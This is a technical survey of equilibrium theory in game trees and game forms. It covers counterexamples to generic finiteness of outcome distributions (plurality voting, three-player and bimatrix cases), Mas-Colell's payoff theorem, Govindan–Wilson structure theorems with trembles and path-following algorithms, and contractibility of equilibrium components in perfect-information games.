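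In elections, many more endings must carry the same payoffs. Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate or abstains, the candidate with the most votes wins, and a lottery breaks ties. With five voters and three candidates, the payoff table has 1,024 cells and therefore 5,120 payoffs, but these depend on only 15 utilities, one for each voter and candidate. If four of the five vote for the same candidate, no voter can change the winner alone. All such profiles are therefore equilibria, however the fifth voter votes or randomizes, even if everyone likes the winner least.

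*On the generic finiteness of equilibrium outcomes in plurality games* (De Sinopoli, 2001) proves that plurality elections have finitely many equilibrium distributions over winners at generic utilities. An earlier version, *Two results about generic non cooperative voting games with plurality rule* (De Sinopoli, 1998), derives this from the fact that, at generic utilities, any equilibrium in which two or more candidates could win is isolated. Each isolated equilibrium is a connected component of the equilibrium set, which has finitely many components, so there are finitely many such equilibria. In every other equilibrium one candidate wins with certainty, so these equilibria produce at most one distribution per candidate.

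For an example of an isolated equilibrium, suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two others rank them a, c, b. If the first two vote for b and the others for c, then b and c each win with probability 1/2. A voter who switches to a, or abstains, makes the candidate that voter likes least win. So a is certain to lose even though every voter likes a best, and this outcome survives small changes in the utilities. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2015), in *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games*, use a larger version of this example.

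They also prove finiteness for negative plurality, where each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. For approval voting, where voters can approve as many candidates as they like, they prove only that there are finitely many equilibrium distributions in which at most three candidates could win, and they leave the general case open. *Generic determinacy of Nash equilibrium in network-formation games* (Pimienta, 2009) proves finiteness for games in which the players' choices determine a network and utilities depend only on the network.

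### A continuum with three players and three results

Govindan and McLennan's counterexample has six results. Litan and colleagues found one with only three, in which player 1 in effect chooses an opponent, player 2 or player 3, and then plays the same game with either. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and the opponent chooses Left or Right without seeing that choice. The results are a, b and c:

| | Left | Right |
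|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | c |
| **Bottom** | b | a |

The tree has eight endings, four for each opponent, and therefore 24 terminal payoffs. But there are only nine utilities, which we can set as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose players 2 and 3 would each go Left with probability 2/3. Against either of them, player 1 gets 3 · 2/3 + 1 · 1/3 = 7/3 from Top and 2 · 2/3 + 3 · 1/3 = 7/3 from Bottom. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between Top and Bottom, and also between the two opponents.

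Player 2 is willing to randomize if player 1 plays Top against player 2 with probability 3/4, because Left then gives 3 · 3/4 + 0 · 1/4 = 9/4 and Right gives 2 · 3/4 + 3 · 1/4 = 9/4. Player 3 has different utilities and is willing to randomize if player 1 plays Top against player 3 with probability 1/4, because Left then gives 3 · 1/4 + 2 · 3/4 = 9/4 and Right gives 0 · 1/4 + 3 · 3/4 = 9/4.

None of these calculations involves the probability λ that player 1 chooses player 3 as the opponent. So there is an equilibrium for every λ from 0 to 1. The results depend on the opponent:

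| Opponent | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | 7/12 | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Player 3 | 5/12 | 6/12 | 1/12 |

The overall probabilities of a, b and c are therefore (7 − 2λ)/12, (2 + 4λ)/12 and (3 − 2λ)/12, and each λ gives a different distribution. Player 1 always gets 7/3. As λ rises from 0 to 1, player 2's expected payoff falls from 2.25 to about 1.42, and player 3's rises from about 2.08 to 2.25.

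The same construction works whenever all three players like a best. Write a₁, b₁ and c₁ for player 1's utilities. If each opponent goes Left with probability

(a₁ − c₁)/(2a₁ − b₁ − c₁),

player 1 is indifferent between all four options. The distribution over results still varies with λ unless players 2 and 3 happen to require the same probability of Top. A small change in the nine utilities therefore does not remove the continuum.

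A small change in the 24 terminal payoffs does remove the continuum. Suppose player 1's payoff after Top and Left against player 3 rises from 3 to 3.1, and no other payoff changes. The randomized equilibrium against player 3 is then worth about 2.355 to player 1, while the one against player 2 is still worth 2.333, so only λ = 1 remains. If the payoff falls to 2.9 instead, playing against player 3 is worth about 2.310, and only λ = 0 remains. No outcome in the family survives both changes. The continuum exists only when the two values are equal. This condition is one equation in the terminal payoffs, but every choice of utilities satisfies it.

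Each outcome with λ strictly between 0 and 1 survives small changes in the utilities, because the changed game has an equilibrium with the same λ and slightly different probabilities of Top and Left. Blume and Zame's continuity argument still applies to game forms in general, so at generic utilities every equilibrium outcome survives small changes in the utilities, even though tied endings can make the number of equilibrium outcomes infinite.

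The game also has equilibria that lead to outcome a with certainty, for instance when player 1 chooses player 2 and they play Top and Left. These equilibria give everyone 3, more than any equilibrium in the continuum. But the conjecture was about all Nash equilibria, so the higher payoffs are no reason to dismiss the continuum.

### Two players: fixed payoffs, varying results

For two players the conjecture remained open until Kukushkin, Litan and Marhuenda (2007), in *On the generic finiteness of equilibrium outcome distributions in bimatrix game forms*, found a counterexample with four results:

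| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | c | a | b | b |
| **Row 2** | d | a | a | b |
| **Row 3** | c | d | b | c |

Let player 1, who chooses the row, have utilities 2, 0, 3 and 1 for a, b, c and d, and let player 2 have utilities 2, 1, 3 and 0. If player 1 plays the rows with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, every column gives player 2 exactly 1.5. If player 2 plays the columns with probabilities

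1/2 − 2t, 3t, 1/2 − 2t, t,

every row gives player 1 exactly 1.5. This is an equilibrium for every t from 0 to 1/4. At t = 0 each of the four results has probability 1/4, while at t = 1/4 the probabilities of a, b, c and d are 9/16, 3/16, 1/16 and 3/16.

Player 1's probabilities must satisfy three equations to make player 2 indifferent between four columns, but only two of the probabilities are free. With independent payoffs there would usually be no solution. In this game form, the results repeat in a way that makes the third equation follow from the other two. Player 2 has three free probabilities and needs to satisfy only two equations to make player 1 indifferent between the rows, which leaves one probability free. Kukushkin and colleagues show that such equilibria exist on an open set of utilities where player 1 prefers both a and c to both b and d, and player 2 likes d least and b second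 least. On this set, the distribution over results varies with t unless the utilities satisfy one further equation.

Both players' expected payoffs stay at 1.5 as t changes. This is a case of the theorem that, for generic utilities, a two-player game form has only finitely many equilibrium payoffs. In *Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Payoffs for Bimatrix Games*, Mas-Colell (2003) traces the theorem to notes from 1990.

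Player 2's equilibrium payoff is fixed because playing column 1 with probability 1/4 and column 3 with probability 3/4 gives player 2 a payoff of 1.5 in every row. In equilibrium player 2 is indifferent between all four columns, so each of them must also be worth 1.5, whatever probabilities player 1 uses. For player 1, the weights −1/4, 3/4 and 1/2 on the rows give a payoff of 1.5 in every column. These weights are not a strategy, since one is negative, but the argument works as long as they add up to 1.

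Such weights need not exist in an arbitrary table. In equilibrium, however, player 2's strategy makes player 1 indifferent between the rows, so for player 1's utilities there are weights on the columns that give the same payoff in every row. Mas-Colell shows that if such weights exist for one generic choice of utilities, they exist for almost every choice, and so also for player 2's utilities. This fixes player 2's payoff, and the same argument with the players reversed fixes player 1's. The players can mix over only finitely many sets of pure strategies, so there are finitely many equilibrium payoffs.

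The argument requires that any two endings tied for one player also be tied for the other. In the deterrence game with a manager on a fixed salary, Fight and Accommodate are tied only for player 2, and player 1 has a continuum of equilibrium payoffs. In a game form, a tie for only one player cannot happen at generic utilities, because two endings are tied for player 2 only if they lead to the same result, and then they are also tied for player 1. The theorem fails with three players, as the payoffs of players 2 and 3 in the earlier example show.

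With four results, fixing the two players' expected payoffs can leave a continuum of distributions. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so three are free, and the two expected payoffs impose two equations, leaving one degree of freedom. With three results, only two probabilities are free, so at generic utilities the two equations determine the distribution. This agrees with the proof in Pimienta's *Generic finiteness of outcome distributions for two-person game forms with three outcomes* (2010) that two-player forms with three results have finitely many equilibrium distributions.

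Litan and Marhuenda (2012), in *Determinacy of equilibrium outcome distributions for zero sum and common utility games*, proved finiteness for two-player forms when the players' interests are identical or exactly opposed. If both players in the example above have player 2's utilities, player 2's probabilities can still vary, but the probabilities of a, b, c and d are always 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. When the players share their utilities, the equilibrium payoff determines these probabilities. For example, if both players' utility from a rises by a small amount, their equilibrium payoff rises by 3/8 of that amount, and this rate is the probability of a.

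Govindan and McLennan proved that with only two results, a and b, the number of players does not matter. Each player who is not indifferent wants either to raise or to lower the probability of a. Along a path of equilibria in which each player keeps using the same set of strategies, players shift probability only among strategies that give them the same payoff, and hence the same probability of a. To first order, the change in the probability of a is the sum of the effects of these shifts, which are all zero. The probability of a is therefore constant on each component of the set of equilibria, and there are finitely many components.

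### Which game forms are safe

These results settle how many results a counterexample needs:

| Results | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| **Two** | always finite | always finite |
| **Three** | always finite | can be infinite |
| **Four or more** | can be infinite | can be infinite |

"Always" here means for generic utilities. The entries for more than three players follow because one can add players whose choices have no effect.

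For forms in which each combination of strategies leads to a definite result, not a lottery, Litan and colleagues proved finiteness in two cases: two-player forms in which one player has at most two strategies or both have three, and three-player forms in which each player has at most two. The three-by-four counterexample is therefore as small as a two-player one can be. To see why two rows are too few, suppose player 2 uses three columns. Player 1 then has one free probability but must satisfy two equations. The proof shows that repeated results can make one of the equations redundant for all utilities only when they also rule out such an equilibrium.

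*Generic finiteness of equilibrium distributions for bimatrix outcome game forms* (Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter, 2018; in print 2020) gives an exact test for larger two-player forms. It applies to equilibria in which both players use all their strategies. There are finitely many equilibrium distributions only if every shift in player 2's probabilities that leaves player 1's payoff from each row unchanged also leaves the probability of each result unchanged, and likewise with the players reversed. The three-by-four example fails this test because changing the column probabilities in the proportions −2, 3, −2 and 1 does not affect player 1's payoffs but raises the probability of *a*.

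One can compute the ranks of two matrices for each result instead of examining every shift. Let k be the largest rank that a player's payoff table can have as the utilities vary. The number of distributions is finite exactly when all these ranks equal 2k. In the example, k is 3, so every rank would have to be 6, but one of the ranks for result a is 7. A computer can easily check this condition.

To cover equilibria that leave some strategies unused, one must delete those strategies and test what remains. A three-by-four form has 7 × 15 = 105 combinations of used strategies. If all of them pass, the whole form has finitely many distributions at generic utilities. A combination that fails may still be harmless, because the players might always want to switch to a deleted strategy. The test does not cover three or more players, and Litan and colleagues describe the general classification of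 game forms as an open problem.

A modeler who writes "for generic payoffs" and cites Kreps and Wilson is therefore assuming that the payoff at every ending can vary independently. If only utilities over results can vary, the modeler needs a theorem about that kind of game or, with two players, the rank test. Mas-Colell's theorem is enough for comparing the players' expected payoffs across equilibria in a two-player model, because those payoffs take only finitely many values, even if the equilibria produce infinitely many probability distributions over results.

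It also matters whether the ties are really exact. In the three-player example, player 1 must be exactly indifferent between playing against player 2 and playing against player 3. If player 1 prefers one of them even slightly, the two sets of endings no longer have the same payoffs, and the continuum shrinks to a single distribution.

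## 2002: Govindan and Wilson's structure theorems for game trees

Kreps and Wilson's finiteness theorem applies when the payoff at every ending can vary independently, but it leaves open how the outcomes at different payoffs are related. Kohlberg and Mertens had answered this question for payoff tables by showing that the equilibrium graph is homeomorphic to the space of tables. In *Structure theorems for game trees* (2002), Govindan and Wilson examined how much of this result holds when only a tree's terminal payoffs can change. They found a tree whose outcome graph is not homeomorphic to the space of payoffs, but they proved that a homeomorphism exists if players must take every path with positive probability. They used this homeomorphism to compute equilibria.

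### An outcome graph with an edge

In the deterrence tree, player 1 again gets w from Out, b from Fight and a from Accommodate, and player 2 gets c from Fight and d from Accommodate. Suppose a > b and d > c, as in the original game, and consider the outcome Out when w = b.

The side branch of the outcome graph ends here, because at nearby payoffs Out is an equilibrium outcome exactly when w ≥ b. No other equilibrium outcome is close to Out, since player 2 would accommodate any entry and player 1 would then do better by always entering. So near this point the outcome graph looks like the half of a six-dimensional space where w ≥ b, with boundary w = b. By a theorem of Brouwer's, no homeomorphism can turn a boundary point of a half-space into an interior point, so the graph is not homeomorphic to a Euclidean space, which has no boundary.

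Govindan and Wilson's own counterexample, which Pahl retells, has a tree of the same shape, but they argue by counting outcomes. If the outcome graph were homeomorphic to the space of payoffs, the projection would have a degree, the same at all payoffs. In the deterrence game with w = −1, "In, then Accommodate" is the only outcome there and at all nearby payoffs, so the degree would have to be +1 or −1. With w = 1 there are two outcomes, each of which counts as +1 or −1, so the degree would have to be −2, 0 or 2.

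The same argument applies to many other trees. Every tree has generic payoffs with only one equilibrium outcome, since we can reward each player so heavily for certain actions that they choose those actions whatever the other players do. A homeomorphism is therefore impossible for any tree that has an even number of equilibrium outcomes at some other generic payoffs.

### Payoffs that are linear in a player's own strategy

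Kohlberg and Mertens's construction relies on the fact that a player's expected payoff in a table is linear in that player's own probabilities. Behavior strategies in a tree do not have this property. In the entry game, if player 1 enters with probability p and then goes left with probability x, and player 2 goes left with probability y, player 1's expected payoff is

2(1 − p) + p(3xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)),

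which contains the product of p and x.

Enabling strategies, which assign probabilities to a player's possible last actions, remove such products. Let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of Out, "In, then left" and "In, then right". Player 1's expected payoff is now

2q₀ + 3y·q₁ + (1 − y)·q₂.

This works in every tree with perfect recall. A player's last action on the way to an ending determines that player's earlier actions on the same path. The probability of the ending is therefore the probability of the chance moves times a single number for each player who moves. If we group the endings by player n's last action, player n's expected payoff becomes a sum of player n's numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on the other players and chance. Endings on paths where player n never moves add a term that player n cannot affect.

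The set of enabling strategies also has fewer dimensions than the set of mixed strategies. In an example of Pahl's, player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 sees the choice and replies left or right. After R, player 1 moves again without seeing the reply. Each player has four plans, so each player's mixed strategies form a tetrahedron. Player 1 has three possible last actions whose probabilities add up to 1, so player 1's enabling strategies form a triangle. Player 2's form a square, because the probabilities of left after L and after R can vary independently. Together, the two players' enabling strategies have four dimensions, while their mixed strategies have six.

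The reduction grows quickly with the size of the tree. If player 2 sees which of ten actions player 1 took and has two replies to each, player 2 has 1,024 plans but only 20 last actions.

In 1996 Bernhard von Stengel introduced a similar description, the sequence form, to compute equilibria faster. It keeps a probability for every sequence of a player's own actions, including sequences after which the player moves again. Enabling strategies keep only the probabilities of complete sequences.

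### Trembles bring back the homeomorphism

Govindan and Wilson restrict each player to a slightly smaller set of enabling strategies that does not touch the boundary of the full set. Every action and every ending then has positive probability, as if players sometimes made mistakes. A restricted equilibrium is a profile of allowed strategies at which no player can gain by switching to another allowed strategy.

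The construction follows Kohlberg and Mertens's, with last actions in place of strategies. For each last action, take the average of the player's payoffs over all the endings with that last action, and set the remainder aside. Then replace the average with

z = (probability of the last action) + (its coefficient).

Payoffs at endings where the player never moved stay as they are.

Suppose that in the deterrence game with w = 1, the probability p of In and the probability f of Fight must both lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Player 1 then enters with positive probability, so player 2 fights as rarely as possible, and f = 0.1. Entering is therefore worth 1.8 to player 1, so p = 0.9.

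| Last action | Average payoff | Probability | Coefficient | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| **In** | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| **Fight** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Accommodate** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Player 1's remainders are −1 at the ending after Fight and +1 at the ending after Accommodate, and all other remainders are zero. In the new game, player 1 therefore gets 1.1 from Out, 1.7 from Fight and 3.7 from Accommodate. Player 2 gets 0.1 from Fight, 1.8 from Accommodate and still 3 from Out. These are terminal payoffs of the same tree, whereas Kohlberg and Mertens's construction leads to a table that no terminal payoffs can produce.

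To go back, we replace each player's z with the nearest allowed strategy. For player 1, the point nearest to (1.1, 2.7) is (0.1, 0.9), and for player 2, the point nearest to (0.1, 1.8) is also (0.1, 0.9). The nearest point is always the equilibrium strategy because payoffs are linear. In equilibrium, moving from a player's strategy toward any other allowed strategy does not raise the player's payoff, so the direction of the move makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the vector of coefficients. In a convex set, a strategy is the allowed point nearest to z exactly when this holds for every such move.

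Subtracting the probabilities from z leaves the coefficients. Player 2's are 0 for Fight and 0.9 for Accommodate. Each is player 2's payoff from the action times the probability of entry, 0.9, so we divide by 0.9 to recover the original payoffs, 0 and 1. Player 1's coefficient for In is 1.8. The remainder contributes −1 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.9 = 0.8, and subtracting this recovers the average of 1.

We need trembles because we divide by the probability of entry. If player 1 could stay out with certainty, both of player 2's coefficients would be zero for any c and d, and we could not recover these payoffs from z. When all players move once, without seeing each other's choices, every action is certain to be available, so the divisor is always 1. We then need no trembles, and the construction is the same as the one for payoff tables.

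We can check that the edge has gone. Keep the other payoffs of the deterrence game and vary w. Player 2 always fights with probability 0.1, so entering is always worth 1.8:

| Payoff w from Out | Restricted equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 1.8 | p = 0.9 |
| 1.8 | any p from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| above 1.8 | p = 0.1 |

The graph of these equilibria over w is a staircase with a single step, which is homeomorphic to a line. The side branch, where player 1 stays out because of the threat to fight, is missing because trembles sometimes force player 2 to respond to an entry, and then player 2 prefers to accommodate.

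As the trembles shrink to zero, the step moves to w = 2, but the branch does not return. The homeomorphism therefore describes only some of the original game's equilibrium outcomes. Demichelis and colleagues obtain a similar result without trembles for subgame-perfect equilibria in trees where every player sees all earlier moves.

### Finding the index with trembles

Pahl showed how a theorem about restricted equilibria can help establish which equilibria of the original game are robust. For small enough trembles, the signs of the restricted equilibria near a component of the original game add up to the component's index, however one chooses the trembles. This is the same number that one gets by changing the payoff table. If some of the restricted equilibria form a continuum, one first breaks it up with a small change in the terminal payoffs and then adds the signs.

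In the deterrence game with w = 1, no restricted equilibrium is near Out, so Out has index 0, as we found earlier from the table. A nonzero index guarantees that a component survives small changes in the terminal payoffs, but Out survives them even though its index is 0.

Pahl also applies the method to the beer–quiche game of Cho and Kreps (1987). Chance makes player 1 strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only player 1 learns which. Player 1 then chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 sees this choice and decides whether to fight. Player 1 gets 2 for avoiding a fight and 1 for the preferred breakfast, which is beer for a strong player and quiche for a weak one. Player 2 prefers to fight only if player 1 is more likely to be weak than strong.

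This game has two equilibrium outcomes. In one, player 1 always has beer, because player 2 would fight a quiche eater with probability at least 1/2. In the other, player 1 always has quiche, because player 2 would fight a beer drinker with probability at least 1/2.

When every action has the same small minimum probability, there are no restricted equilibria near the quiche outcome. In such an equilibrium, a weak player 1 would get about 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, and so would drink beer with only the minimum probability. A strong player 1 would drink beer at least that often, so a beer drinker would be weak with probability at most 0.1, and player 2 would fight beer drinkers as rarely as possible. But then a strong player 1 would get nearly 3 from beer and only about 2 from quiche, and would switch to beer. The quiche outcome therefore has index 0, and since the indices add up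 to 1, the beer outcome has index +1.

This method also uses smaller matrices than the usual normal-form calculation, because the Jacobian has one row for each last action instead of one for each plan.

### The pieces of the graph without trembles

Govindan and Wilson prove that, without trembles, the outcome graph is the closure of finitely many pieces, each diffeomorphic to a connected open set of payoffs. That is, a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse takes each piece onto such a set, and the pieces together with their limit points make up the whole graph.

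For the deterrence tree we can use seven pieces, one for each combination of actions that the players may use:

| Actions in use | Conditions on the payoffs | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Out | w greater than the smaller of a and b | none |
| In, Accommodate | w < a, c < d | none |
| In, Fight | w < b, c > d | none |
| In, both replies | c = d, w < bf + a(1 − f) | f |
| Out and In, Accommodate | w = a, c < d | p |
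| Out and In, Fight | w = b, c > d | p |
| Out and In, both replies | c = d, w = bf + a(1 − f) | p, f |

The payoffs in the last four rows satisfy equations, so they do not form open sets. But, as in the 2001 proof, free probabilities make up for the lost dimensions. For example, mixtures of Out and "In, then Accommodate" require w = a. If we match each mixture with the payoffs in which a + p replaces w, the matched payoffs fill the open set where w is between a and a + 1 and c < d.

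This theorem, like the dimension count in the 2001 proof, implies that there are finitely many outcomes at generic payoffs. It also covers exceptional payoffs, where Blume and Zame's continuity theorem gives no information. Every outcome there belongs to one of the full-dimensional pieces or is a limit of outcomes that do. For example, the outcome "In, then Fight with probability 0.3" requires c = d and belongs to a family in which f varies freely.

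The theorem does not determine how the pieces join, so it allows edges like the one at w = b, where the piece for Out ends and no other piece starts.

### Following equilibria from an easy game

Govindan and Wilson used the homeomorphism to construct an algorithm. It assigns a bonus to each last action and multiplies all the bonuses by a number λ. The bonuses should ensure that for large λ there is only one restricted equilibrium, which is easy to find. One way is to pick an action at every information set and penalize players for every departure from these actions. The algorithm then lowers λ to 0, where the bonuses vanish, and tracks the equilibrium along the way.

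Because the graph is homeomorphic to the space of payoffs, the restricted equilibria over a generic line of payoffs form curves without branches or dead ends. The curve that starts at the easy game cannot return there, since that game has only one equilibrium. It also cannot go to infinity at moderate values of λ, so it must reach λ = 0.

The curve may double back before or after it gets there. Take the two-by-two game after In in the entry game, and give player 1 a bonus of λ for going left. This game needs no trembles, since both players always move. Going left instead of right gains player 1

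4y − 1 + λ,

and it still gains player 2 4x − 3. When λ is greater than 1, the only equilibrium is for both to go left. From there the curve runs as follows:

| Stretch of the curve | λ | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left | falls to −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 starts to mix | stays at −3 | falls from 1 to 3/4 | 1 |
| Both mix | rises from −3 to 1 | 3/4 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Player 1 moves to right | stays at 1 | falls from 3/4 to 0 | 0 |
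| Both go right | falls from 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curve crosses λ = 0 three times, once at each equilibrium of the original game. The algorithm treats λ as another unknown and follows the curve even where λ has to rise. An algorithm that only lowered λ would get stuck at −3.

Along each stretch, the equilibria solve a fixed system of polynomial equations. A computer can find the direction of the curve from the derivatives, take a small step and correct the error with Newton's method. The curve has a corner wherever a probability reaches or leaves its limit, which is why *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) calls the 2002 algorithm piecewise differentiable.

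In the deterrence game, the algorithm could fail without trembles. Suppose we start at w = 3 with Out, where any entry would certainly be fought, and lower w to −1. Out remains an equilibrium outcome down to w = 0 and then disappears, leaving no nearby equilibrium to follow. With trembles of 0.1, the curve has a step at w = 1.8, where p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and then continues to w = −1.

The result is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game. With w = 1 and trembles of 0.01, the algorithm ends at p = 0.99 and f = 0.01, where each player could gain just under 0.01 by dropping the trembles.

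When payoffs are close to a tie, the size of the trembles can determine which outcome the algorithm finds. Suppose w = 1.99. With trembles of 0.01, entering is worth 1.98, so the algorithm ends near Out. With trembles of 0.001, entering is worth 1.998, so it ends near "In, then Accommodate". Both are equilibrium outcomes of the original game, but only the second is subgame perfect, so the computation is worth repeating with smaller trembles.

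### Later methods and software

With two players, the calculation is simpler because each player's coefficients are linear in the other player's enabling strategy. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2000), in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, had already given an algorithm for two-player trees that follows a path of straight segments. It uses the sequence form, which grows in proportion to the tree. It finds a normal-form perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is also optimal against some sequence of nearby strategies that give every complete plan positive probability.

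In 2003, Govindan and Wilson published a "global Newton method" for computing equilibria, and in 2009 they published a version for stochastic games, in which players move between states over time. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, includes the 2003 method in code based on a program by Blum and Shelton. Turocy explains that the method adds a bonus large enough to leave a single equilibrium, then traces the curve back to the original game. It can find several equilibria if the curve crosses the original game more than once, but it may miss others.

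Robert Wilson's older method, published in 1971, took much longer to become practical. In *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin give the first description of it detailed enough to implement, including for games with ties.

Recent work on trees tries to remove the corners, which slow computation. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) constructs a smooth path for any number of players. Hou does the same for Nash equilibria. Both methods add logarithms of the players' probabilities to their payoffs, much as Harsanyi did in 1973. Every ending therefore has positive probability along the path, without a fixed minimum, and the path leads toward an exact equilibrium.

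## 2002 to 2024: trees in which every player sees every earlier move

In a perfect-information game, such as the deterrence game, every player sees all earlier moves, so each information set is a single node that starts a subgame. Backward induction solves such a game by finding the best choice at each of the last decision nodes, replacing those nodes with the resulting payoffs, and repeating until it reaches the root. Without ties, this gives exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

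Such games usually have other Nash equilibria too. In 2002, Demichelis and colleagues proved that at generic payoffs every connected component of the set of Nash equilibria contains a pure equilibrium and is contractible, which means that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. Each component therefore has no holes. The final version of their paper appeared in the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 2004.

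Takahashi and Tercieux (2020) point out in *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs* that a tree with no chance moves has finitely many equilibrium outcomes if no player gets the same payoff at two endings. Suppose a player randomizes at a node that play reaches, and nobody randomizes after it. Each action then leads to a single ending, so the player would have to be indifferent between two different payoffs. Hence nobody randomizes on the path, and every equilibrium outcome is a single ending. An outcome that survives a small payoff change therefore stays exactly the same.

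### A component with a curved boundary

In a three-player example from Demichelis and colleagues, player 1 can stop, with payoffs (5, 0, 0), or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can stop, with payoffs (0, 3, 3), or pass to player 3, who chooses between (9, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1).

Player 3 chooses (9, 1, 2) to get 2 instead of 1. Player 2 then stops, because stopping gives 3 and passing gives 1. Player 1 also stops, because stopping gives 5 and passing gives 0. The smallest of these differences is 1, so the subgame-perfect equilibrium stays the same if every payoff changes by less than 1/2.

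The game has no other equilibrium outcome. Player 2 never gets more than 2 from passing, so if player 1 passes with positive probability, player 2 stops and player 1 gets 0. But there are many equilibria in which player 1 stops. Let y be the probability that player 2 would stop, and z the probability that player 3 would choose (9, 1, 2). Player 1 is willing to stop if

(1 − y)(9z + 1 − z) = (1 − y)(1 + 8z) ≤ 5,

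which is the same as

y ≥ (8z − 4)/(1 + 8z).

If z is at most 1/2, any y will do. At z = 1, y must be at least 4/9.

This component is not convex. It contains the points y = 0, z = 1/2 and y = 4/9, z = 1, where passing gives player 1 exactly 5. Halfway between them, at y = 2/9 and z = 3/4, passing gives 49/9, or about 5.44, so player 1 would pass.

With two players, every component is convex at generic payoffs, provided that we describe it in mixed strategies. To see why this matters, suppose player 2 also makes player 3's choice, and keeps the same payoffs. In behavior strategies the condition on y and z is the same as before, and so is the curved boundary. But if q and r are the probabilities of the plans "pass, then (9, 1)" and "pass, then (1, 2)", the condition becomes

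9q + r ≤ 5,

which is linear and describes a convex set. Two separate players cannot coordinate their plans in this way, so the product in the original inequality remains.

### Shrinking a component to a point

Demichelis and colleagues contract a component by starting at the last nodes off the path and working backward. At each node, they move behavior toward whatever is worst for the player whose deviation leads there. In the example, we first lower z to 0 and then raise y to 1. Both steps make passing less attractive to player 1, so every profile along the way is an equilibrium. Moving toward the subgame-perfect choices in the same order could fail, because raising z to 1 when y = 0 and z = 0 would give player 1 a payoff of 9 from passing.

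The proof in the 2002 working paper needs a correction when the deviating player moves again later. Suppose player 1 can stop and get 1, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives 0.5 to player 1, or pass back to player 1, who chooses between 0 and 10. Under the paper's rule, player 1 chooses 0 at the end, so player 2 passes, since 0 is less than 0.5. But player 1 could pass and then take the 10. If the deviating player instead makes the best choice at such nodes, player 2 stops under the rule, and the contraction works.

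The contraction ends at a profile that depends only on the outcome, so all equilibria with the same outcome belong to one component. When players move simultaneously, equilibria with the same outcome can belong to different components, as in the earlier game where players 2 and 3 deter entry by matching each other's choices. If player 3 could see player 2's choice in that game, the two sets of equilibria with Out would join, because player 3 could match either choice.

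The final profile is also pure, since no player randomizes on the equilibrium path and each punishment is a single action. At generic payoffs, this holds even with chance moves. By contrast, in the entry game, the two-by-two game that follows In has a component consisting of a single mixed equilibrium.

Demichelis and colleagues explain why the backward-induction component has index +1 and all others have index 0. A component with a nonzero index contains a proper equilibrium, which has the same outcome as some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the tree. The tree has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, so only its component can have a nonzero index, and that index must be +1 because the indices add up to +1. Trembles lead to the same answer, because play then reaches every node and backward induction determines the only restricted equilibrium.

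This result applies to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population. Demichelis and Ritzberger had shown in 2000 that, under a wide class of dynamics, a component can be asymptotically stable only if its index equals its Euler characteristic. A component is asymptotically stable if behavior that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. The Euler characteristic of any contractible set is 1, so only the backward-induction component can be asymptotically stable. Cressman and Schlag (1998) found a perfect-information game in which even that component is unstable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution.

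### Ties can create a loop

Contractibility can fail when there are ties. Demichelis and colleagues use the same tree with these payoffs:

- (0, 0, 0) if player 1 stops.
- (0, 0, 0) if player 2 stops.
- (2, −1, 0) or (−1, 2, 0) if both pass, depending on player 3's choice.

Player 3 is indifferent. Let z now be the probability of (2, −1, 0), p the probability that player 1 passes, and y again the probability that player 2 stops. Player 1's expected payoff from passing is (1 − y)(3z − 1), and player 2's is 2 − 3z. Each of them gets 0 from stopping.

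| z | Nash equilibria | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | p = 0, any y | p = 0, y = 0 |
| 1/3 | p = 0, any y; and y = 0, any p | y = 0, any p |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | p = 1, y = 0; and p = 0, y = 1 | p = 1, y = 0 |
| 2/3 | p = 1, any y; and y = 1, any p | the same |
| above 2/3 | y = 1, any p | the same |

When z is between 1/3 and 2/3, either both players pass or both plan to stop. These two families of equilibria connect at z = 1/3 and below, and again at z = 2/3 and above, so they form a loop, which cannot be shrunk to a point within itself.

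Subgame perfection removes the equilibria in which player 2 plans to stop although passing would be better, so the remaining equilibria no longer form a closed loop. Demichelis and colleagues prove that the set of subgame-perfect equilibria is contractible in every perfect-information game, including games with payoff ties. For any fixed behavior later in the tree, the best choices at a node, including mixtures, form a convex set, so one can contract the set of equilibria one node at a time.

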